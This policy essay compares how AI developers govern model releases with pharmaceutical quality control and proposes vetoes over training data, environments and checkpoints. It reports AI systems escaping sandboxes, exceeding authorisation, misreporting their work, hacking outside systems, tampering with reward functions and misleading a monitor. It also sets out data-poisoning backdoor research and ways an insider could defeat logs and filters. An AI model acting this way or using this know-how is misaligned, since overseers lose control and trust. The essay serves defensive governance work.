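OpenAI staff write two reports on a new frontier model, one about its dangerous capabilities and one about the safeguards against them. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are company leaders from several departments, reviews both and judges how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it revised this procedure in 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

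The advisory group is therefore in much the same position as the consultants Ranbaxy hired, though executives may find its members harder to ignore because they are more senior than most consultants.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. OpenAI (2025) described it as having authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as a member, and removed him that September. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* lists four key members at that point: Zico Kolter, the chair and a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

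State attorneys general gave the committee's authority to halt a release some outside backing when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that safety would be prioritised. Delaware's attorney general said the committee would stay with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and could halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair could not sit on the board of the for-profit company.

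Under these terms, the committee can reject a release, which the advisory group can't do, and the committee's members don't train models. If a pharmaceutical quality unit is busy or undecided, the batch stays in quarantine. OpenAI's committee instead oversees releases and can intervene, so a model may go out if the committee doesn't hear of a problem in time. Its members have other jobs, and they learn about safety tests largely through briefings from the company's leadership.

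OpenAI has recently begun to review models well before their public launch. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company divided a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, and said that a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

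These stages come close to defining release as the moment a checkpoint leaves the team that trained it. OpenAI is less clear about who conducts the reviews, writing only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and that the board committee oversees them. If the people who built a model also decide whether it passes, the review is a useful checklist but lacks the separation of duties that drug regulators expect.

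OpenAI can also stop training altogether. In September 2026, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Halting training took more authority than withholding a product, but OpenAI did it after the agent had already reached the internet.

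It also matters who can change the standard that a model has to meet. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). At that level, its policy requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Later that month, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of the policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

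A drug company can't change a specification without its quality unit's approval. OpenAI may well need new rules as models gain new capabilities, but its process for changing them is looser, at least for its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy on how it complies with Californian and European law. The advisory group, several senior officers or the executive leadership can propose a change, and the legal department manages the process. The board committee receives important changes "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to refuse them.

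### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the release decision rested with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, who decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Kaplan, a co-founder, was also the company's chief science officer, so he would probably have failed ICH's test of independence from production. The board ranks above both of them, and a separate trust has the power to choose most of its members. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

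Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may lose the market to a careless one. But the exception applies when competition is close, which is also when executives are most tempted to release a doubtful model. Drug manufacturers have no such exception and can't ship a batch that failed its sterility test, even if a competitor is about to ship its own.

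Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability. A company governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The same version extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

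Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave the release decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 assigned risks to named owners inside the company but described no separate body to approve releases.

| Who reviews | Who appoints and removes them | What they see | Can they reject? | Who can overrule them | What they cover |
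|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | No, they advise | Company leadership | Mainly release, with some reviews of training and internal use |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Mostly briefings from leadership | Yes | Probably the Foundation's board | Release, with oversight of development |
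| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | The board appoints the chief executive | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Yes | Probably the board | Release and further training |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 policy) | Probably senior management | Safety cases | Yes, above set capability levels | Probably senior management | Release and some internal use |
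| Meta's leadership team (2025 policy) | Probably the chief executive | Risk assessments | Yes | Probably the chief executive | Release, and development at the highest risk level |

The entries marked "probably" follow from how companies normally work, since a board or chief executive can usually replace the people below them.

In every row, the reviewers work mainly from documents that other staff wrote for them, whereas a quality unit reads the batch record itself. An AI reviewer who sees only a capabilities report may learn that a model scored well on a test but not that somebody added an unexplained dataset the week before. None of the policies requires these reviewers to approve each training dataset. These gaps matter more for a model that somebody has tampered with and trained to pass the tests than for a flawed model whose faults appear in testing.

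### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI published a frank explanation the following week. The new version had done well in the company's standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured flattery, so they had no measurements to support their concern. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In its explanation, the company did not identify who made the decision.

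Drug companies would recognise this as a product that met its specification because the specification lacked a test for the problem. A quality unit would have had the authority to act on the testers' doubts, but a quality manager with only a feeling that something was wrong might also have given way to good results and an impatient launch team.

OpenAI's existing bodies were poorly placed to deal with excessive flattery, because the Preparedness Framework concerns severe harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company responded by promising to treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. That promise would give the testers' judgement more weight, but it did not give them a veto.

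### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026, announcing on the 28th that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. It had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October.

This time the safety staff had test results. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays the Wall Street Journal's original report that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking the user's permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not name them.

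The model had also improved in that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authorised limits. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

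*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Jain explained the delay publicly, but neither Jain's quoted statements nor the news accounts identify whether the Safety Advisory Group, Altman or the board committee had the final say. The case shows that OpenAI can hold back a finished model on safety grounds, but not that anyone inside the company had a veto, meaning the power to do so against Altman's wishes.

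Circumstances also made this decision easier than most. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and Altman had publicly endorsed a slowdown. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The company was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so disappointed customers would still have a model to use. A better test would be a model that a company badly needs, at a time when nobody outside the company is asking for caution.

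Testers had evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra because it misbehaved while they were watching, but they would have found nothing to report in a model with a well-hidden secret loyalty.

### What laws and pledges require

Outside rules mostly require AI developers to have internal governance and to describe it, leaving them to decide who can stop a release.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance for carrying it out. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires an internal channel for anonymous reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, much less than the sales a drug company can lose when FDA blocks its imports. A developer could give its chief executive the final decision on release and still comply,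 provided it published an accurate description of that arrangement and followed it.

The law's focus on catastrophe also limits what these frameworks cover. OpenAI's framework for complying with SB 53 and the EU code of practice includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its four categories are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The GPT-4o update would probably have fallen outside all of them. An insider who secretly altered a model's goals might cause a catastrophe, but in the framework OpenAI treats insiders mainly as a security problem. It screens staff, monitors for unusual activity and requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights. These precautions are sensible, but they don't give anyone reviewing a release the task of looking for tampering.

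That framework applies to models released to the public. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will circumvent oversight. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks. A subsidiary's board could in principle object to a release, but the parent company would normally choose its members.

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such a committee could come to resemble OpenAI's committee, but the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

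Government can also influence releases without formal power to block them. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with separate approval for each customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A company that wants good relations with the government may treat such a request as an order. But this influence depends on officials' attention and goodwill, and a later administration could just as easily press a company to release faster.

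Courts may eventually impose firmer requirements. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during testing. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and asks a judge to order changes in its practices. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The allegations remain unproven. If the state wins or OpenAI settles, the result could resemble Ranbaxy's consent decree.

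### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give each evaluator checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on its needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

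On paper, this is better evidence than most of the internal reviewers in the table receive. Apollo's assignment also comes closest to addressing hidden goals. Its team of six will spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour and whether models have attempted it during internal use. Its main concern is a model that turns against the company as a whole. A secret loyalty planted by an insider is a different problem, because that insider might help decide which checkpoints and data Apollo receives.

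Critics think the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics, that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

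At Akorn and Ranbaxy, the decisive information came from insiders who contacted someone outside the company. A frightened employee is unlikely to speak freely to an evaluator who has to tell the employer first. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their secrets, and some limits may be unavoidable in a first trial, but requiring evaluators to tell the employer first removes much of the benefit of having outside evaluators on site.

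The rules on publication are stronger. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee that it can't establish independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish it, and may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm it. thezvi considers the four organisations good choices but argues that the programme doesn't provide the employee-level access Altman promised.

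The agreements give the evaluators the right to investigate and report. OpenAI still decides whether to release the model.

### Internal auditors and units that reject

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI developers should set up permanent internal audit departments like those common in banks and other large firms. An internal auditor checks whether a company's risk management works and reports directly to the board, which makes the auditor organisationally independent of senior management.

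Schuett bases the proposal on the "three lines" model of risk management. The first line provides the product and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line supplies expertise and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, stays out of daily operations and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. At an AI developer, the researchers who train a model and the product team that launches it would be in the first line, and a safety team that tests it would be in the second. An auditor would check whether the safety team ran the right tests, whether anyone changed the results, and whether executives followed the rules when they approved the launch.

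Auditors can report to the board, which is a better reporting line than US drug rules guarantee to a quality unit, but they have less power over the product. A quality manager who finds a doubtful batch record can keep the batch in the warehouse, but when an auditor reports an equally doubtful training record, the model stays on sale unless the board acts. In drug companies, the quality unit commonly does both the auditing and the holding back of batches.

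Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three subjects that an auditor could examine:

- Audits of the model test its behaviour and safeguards. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, slow down releases and go out of date quickly.
- Audits of the surrounding systems check such things as access controls, logs and monitoring. They need less specialist AI knowledge and stay useful for longer.
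- Audits of governance look at who makes decisions, including release gates and the controls on overriding them. They cost least and last longest, but say little about whether a particular model is safe.

System audits seem most useful against deliberate tampering, because they could show that somebody was able to change a training run without leaving a record. Cerulean found this kind of weakness at Akorn. Governance audits would be more useful in the ordinary commercial case, for example if executives regularly granted themselves exceptions to the release rules.

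The two roles also differ in timing. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who visited once a year would arrive, on average, after about three releases. More frequent or continuous audits would reduce the delay but take up more of the developers' time. An auditor who had to approve every model before launch would in effect be a release body, and someone else would then need to check whether those approvals were sound.

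The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already encourages some form of audit. Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets each company choose whether employees or outsiders do the assessment. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, because insiders can see more sensitive information and outsiders are more credible.

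Schuett acknowledges that senior management can capture an internal auditor, that audits add friction, and that the benefits depend on auditors being good enough to recognise bad practice. Studies in other industries have associated internal audit with better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

A release body and an auditor could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If a chief executive released a model that the body had rejected, an auditor with access to the deployment logs could find out and tell the board. The auditor could also notice if the body had stopped rejecting models, or if it approved them without opening the training records. But the auditor's report could be ignored, just as Akorn's chief executive didn't read the reports of his internal auditors. Somebody on the board would have to read it and be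 willing to confront the chief executive.

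## A veto over training data

A drug factory's quality unit makes its first decision when the ingredients arrive, long before there is a product to test. A release body could start equally early by deciding which data a team may train on. In a rough note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the research group Forethought guesses that developers currently audit only the finished model. Forethought would prefer that they also track all the data that goes into a model, in records that nobody can secretly alter.

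### From a drum of powder to a folder of files

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to supply 20,000 sample answers to medical questions for post-training. The contractor has to identify itself, the people who wrote the answers and any AI model they used. For text from the web, IAPS recommends recording its URL and when it was collected.

Before the answers arrive, the training team writes a specification. It might require that licensed doctors write the answers without AI help, that each answer be 100 to 500 words long, and that none promote any company's products. The release body approves the specification in advance, so the team can't loosen it if the delivery falls short.

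The files then go into quarantine. A warehouse can quarantine a drum of powder by putting it on a labelled shelf, but anyone with access to a file can copy it. The developer therefore has to stop its training software from reading any unapproved copy, wherever it is stored.

Software then tests the dataset by checking the format and looking for duplicates and banned content, and people read a random sample. The equivalent of a drug maker's identity test is to confirm that the files are the ones the contractor sent. The release body then approves or rejects the dataset as a whole.

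Finally, a record has to link the data the body approved to the data the team used. Drug factories rely on labels to track their ingredients this way, and a label may be on the wrong container. Software can check the data itself, so this step can be more reliable for training data than for drug ingredients.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, so an altered file has almost no chance of matching the original's by luck. Nobody has found a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash.

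A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, recommends using hashes and signatures to verify both training datasets and model code.

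These tools prove that data is unchanged, not that it is harmless, a limit they share with tamper-evident packaging on medicines. If the contractor's files already contained something dangerous when the release body signed them, the hashes will still match on the day of training.

### An extra file

The 20,000 medical answers arrive in 40 files of 500. The release body approves them on Monday. Its software lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, then hashes and signs the manifest. On Thursday an engineer adds another file containing 200 answers. On Friday, before training starts, the training software makes a new manifest from the folder and compares it with the signed one.

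| | Approved on Monday | Found on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 40 | 41 |
| Answers | 20,000 | 20,200 |
| First characters of the manifest's hash | 7c1e | b409 |

The software won't start, and it alerts the release body. If the engineer had edited an approved file instead, there would still be 40 files, but that file's hash and the manifest's hash would both be wrong.

Nobody has to decide whether the engineer meant harm before stopping the run. Perhaps the dataset had too few questions about children and the engineer was trying to help. In that case the team can submit the new file for approval. One person could read all 200 answers in about four hours if each is 300 words long. If nobody can explain the file, the release body should check what else the same account has changed.

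In practice, teams have good reasons to filter, reorder and convert data after approval, and each change produces a new hash. IAPS recommends logging every such transformation. The release body could also approve the conversion program, run it again on the approved files and check that the output matches the training data. This requires a program that gives the same output every time, so one that shuffles data at random would have to record the seed number it used. The training software should also check each file as it reads it, because somebody could otherwise replace a file after an earlier check.

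### When one person controls the data and the log

Now suppose the engineer runs the infrastructure team, can edit both the data and the approval log, and has a copy of the signing key. The engineer adds the file, makes a new manifest that lists 41 files, signs it and deletes Monday's entry from the log. On Friday everything matches and the run starts. The consultants who visited Akorn's Decatur plant found a similar weakness in its electronic records.

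One common defence is to chain the log entries together, by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is the hash function. If somebody changes Monday's entry, its hash changes, so Tuesday's hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes in seconds. The chain exposes the change only if somebody else has kept a copy of a hash from before the change.

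The developer could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. If Monday's hash is missing from the log on Friday, somebody has rewritten the log. The 64-character hash reveals practically nothing about the data, so trade secrecy is a poor reason not to send it.

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends keeping logs in backup storage where they can't be changed, and limiting who can start or modify training. IAPS adds write-once storage for data, regular hash checks, and a requirement that more than one person authorise any change to a dataset. At a developer with a release body, the training team could control the data, the release body could hold the signing key, and a third group could control the log. An engineer would then need help from both of the other groups to add a file secretly, or have to break into their systems.

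These controls are weaker against a head of research, who might order staff to switch off the check for one urgent run or start a run on machines the check doesn't cover. The developer can at least make the software automatically report every override to the outside auditor.

A culprit could also get bad data approved without tampering with the record. How easy this would be depends on how much bad data it takes to alter a model and whether a reviewer would recognise the data as bad.

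### How little data can alter a model

Surprisingly little poisoned data is needed to change a model's behavior, at least for simple changes. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to try to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase.

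The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, which made almost no difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data (1.6 parts per million). Chemists have instruments that can measure some contaminants at that level, but nobody has an equivalent for text.

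Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on smaller datasets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the backdoor.

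The researchers chose these narrow behaviours partly because they were easy to measure. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors, and the researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. The largest model was also small by current standards. A secret loyalty that requires judgement across many situations might need much more data, or might be impossible to instil this way.

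A reviewer could in principle have recognised the poisoned documents in that study by reading them. Other research suggests that reading the data doesn't always reveal a problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output has no apparent connection to the trait. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, had it generate unrelated material, and trained a "student" model on the result. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes the material as mainly sequences of numbers, though Cloud and colleagues also used code and written reasoning. Their filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data for breaking the format, but students still picked up some of the traits.

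Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Later studies differ on how robust it is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared in small open models only when they used LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on, and not when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended heavily on context. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had no instructions.

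Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex traits in Qwen models with 9 to 35 billion parameters:

- A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions. After training on those answers, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, against 95% for the teacher.
- A teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences did so for 23.5% of prompts with those names, and never for prompts with men's names.
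- A teacher tried to cheat in every game of computer chess. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

The French experiment is the most relevant to tampering, because the student learned a hidden condition as well as a behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues mention secret loyalties as a reason for their research, but they tested simpler substitutes, and their students remained well short of the teachers. Because every student was trained with LoRA, the results don't answer Nief and colleagues, and a developer that trains all of a model's weights may face less risk.

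Two other studies bear on what a reviewer should look for. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases instead of numbers. Two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student, two weakly and one not at all, although the researchers couldn't rule out slight differences in meaning between the paraphrases. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can acquire related traits as well as the teacher's own, so a test for only the teacher's exact trait may miss a change.

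### Too much data to read

IAPS uses the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 2.5 million working years to read them all. Reading a random sample wouldn't help much either, because if 250 out of 100 billion documents were poisoned, a sample of a million would have only a 0.25% chance of including any of them.

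Automatic filters can scan all the training data, but they make mistakes. IAPS calculates that if 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, an attacker could defeat a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text by planting about 287 million tokens, or only 0.00029% of the data. IAPS takes this as a sign of how accurate filters need to be. But the filter also forces the attacker to plant about 250,000 documents instead of 250, which is a serious obstacle for an insider if the developer tracks every file.

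Developers can already use AI to search enormous amounts of text. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic knew to look for things like web addresses, but a reviewer of training data may not know what poisoned data looks like. An AI reader can also be misled by the text it reviews. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the most worrying incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the outside systems as simulated.

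The best response is to review small, influential datasets more strictly. At 300 words each, the 20,000 medical answers come to 6 million words, which ten people could read in a week. If 250 of the answers were poisoned, a random sample of 300 would have a 98% chance of including at least one, though the reader would still have to recognise it. For pretraining data, the release body could rely mostly on filters and records of origin.

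Developers may be doing the opposite. IAPS thinks they probably vet post-training data less than pretraining data, because they worry about strangers planting text on the web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. An insider who can study the filters can also design data to get past them. IAPS therefore suggests dividing the filtering work so that few people understand all of it, and planting known bad samples to see whether the filters catch them. Repeat readings in the Gujarat pollution experiment similarly checked whether the auditors did their job.

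### No agreed specification for safe data

A drug company can specify that an ingredient must be at least 99% pure and contain no more than a certain amount of lead, but nobody can write a list of tests that guarantees a dataset will produce a safe model, because the effect of an example depends on the model, the rest of the data and the training method. Anthropic searched its models and training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, for the source of the biased reasoning in the security incidents, and didn't find a definitive cause. If a developer can't explain a behaviour afterwards with full access to the data, a release body can hardly expect to predict it from the data alone.

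The release body could still require a known source, a complete history of changes and a reason for including each file, and reject any dataset without them. Drug law applies the same principle to adulterated medicines. This rule would catch the unexplained file in the medical dataset and make honest mistakes easier to trace, but it wouldn't catch harmful answers that a trusted contractor wrote in the approved format.

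### When the supplier is a model

AI developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If subliminal learning works outside the laboratory, a reviewer can't clear such text for training just by reading it. IAPS described a case in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned post-training data even when researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

The release body could instead judge data by the model that generated it. IAPS recommends recording which model generated each sample. A developer could go further and accept data only from checkpoints the release body had approved. If the body later rejected one of those checkpoints, all data from that checkpoint would go back into quarantine, along with any model trained on it.

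This policy should cover text that a model has only rewritten, given the results with paraphrases. It should probably also cover text from unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model, but also cites evidence of transfer between different models. The most suspicious material may be data that someone with access to the unfinished model generates midway through training. Forethought suggests accepting such data only after someone has tracked and vetted its origin.

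None of this helps if the approved model has an undetected fault. The fault would then pass to the model's successors under a validly signed approval.

### Reward functions and training environments

Some of the strongest influences on a model are the training environments and reward functions used in reinforcement learning, which aren't datasets. The model works inside an environment, such as a simulated computer with a broken program to fix, and a reward function, usually code or another model, scores each attempt. The model produces the data as it works, so nobody can approve that data in advance.

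The nearest equivalent to training environments and reward functions in a drug factory is a production procedure, which the quality unit approves before anyone uses it. A release body could approve environments and reward functions in the same way. These are mostly files, so the developer can hash and sign them like a dataset. The signed manifest should also include the settings that connect them, because a harmless environment with the wrong settings can still train the wrong behavior.

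Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a system somewhat like this and the problems that led to it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Some of these environments let the model earn a high score by cheating. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Several faulty settings caused this, and a review limited to datasets would have missed them.

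In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and introduced an agreed specification for rewards and environments. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of its environments, which could return to training only after they were repaired and certified again. OpenAI imposed a similar quarantine for security reasons in August 2026, keeping many training and evaluation jobs paused until staff had moved them to better-protected systems.

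To see what the faulty environments could do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real ones that rewarded cheating. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its restricted system, attacked outside computers and tampered with its own reward function. It had behaved much better before this training. Anthropic had deliberately concentrated the faulty environments, so the experiment does not measure how much harm they do in a normal run. These faults were accidental. An insider who wanted to shape a model's goals could design a subtler one, possibly by changing a single line of a short reward function. Reviewers should therefore read every line of a reward function and ask what behaviour would earn the highest score.

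Anthropic's certification also failed in a way that a drug inspector would recognise, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automatic monitors' warnings as false alarms. As a result, faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, but doesn't say in its account who can dismiss one or whether those people also build environments. A release body would need to make the final decision on these warnings, as a quality unit does on investigations, especially when the team that built the environment is waiting to start a run.

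## A veto over checkpoints

A release body that has approved the data and environments for a training run still has to judge the resulting model. Suppose a developer has built a coding assistant and wants to release it to its own engineers first and to customers a month later. The training team picks a checkpoint and submits it to the release body.

The release body could then follow much the same steps as a quality unit reviewing a batch of vials. It would hash the weights and compare the result with the training log, so that the team can't submit one checkpoint and release another. Next it would read the training record, which should list every dataset, environment and setting in the order the software used them, along with each crash, restart and manual change. If an engineer restarted the run with different rewards, the team would have to explain why. The body would then read the test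 results and run some tests of its own that the training team hasn't seen.

Finally, the body approves the checkpoint, rejects it or sends it back for more training. An approval should cover a stated use, as a medicine's licence does. For example, the body might allow the assistant to suggest code that a person reads before running, but not to work overnight with access to the systems that train the next model. Before any extra training, the body should approve a written plan for it, as a quality unit does before anyone reprocesses a batch. After the training, it should test the new version with fresh questions.

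### The model in service

An approval does little if the company can then deploy a different model. Staff can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

This happened at least twice at xAI in 2025. In February, users found that the prompt for its model Grok included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that the company reversed it once people pointed it out.

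In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, somebody had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic, bypassing the company's review process for prompt changes. The statement did not name the person. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

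Neither change altered the weights, so a release body that checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong. Both changes were crude enough that users noticed them. An instruction that applied only to one customer's conversations could have lasted much longer.

An approval should therefore list the system prompt, the tools and the filters as well as the weights, and the software that serves the model should load nothing else. Some changes will be legitimate. For example, engineers often compress a model's weights to make it run faster. This changes the hash and may slightly change the behaviour, so the release body would need to test the compressed version too.

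An attacker could also replace the whole model. Forethought thinks this may be much easier than poisoning training data. The attacker can train or prompt a copy to be loyal without disguising the data, then substitute it for a model that has already passed its audit. Forethought suspects that leading developers don't reliably prevent such swaps.

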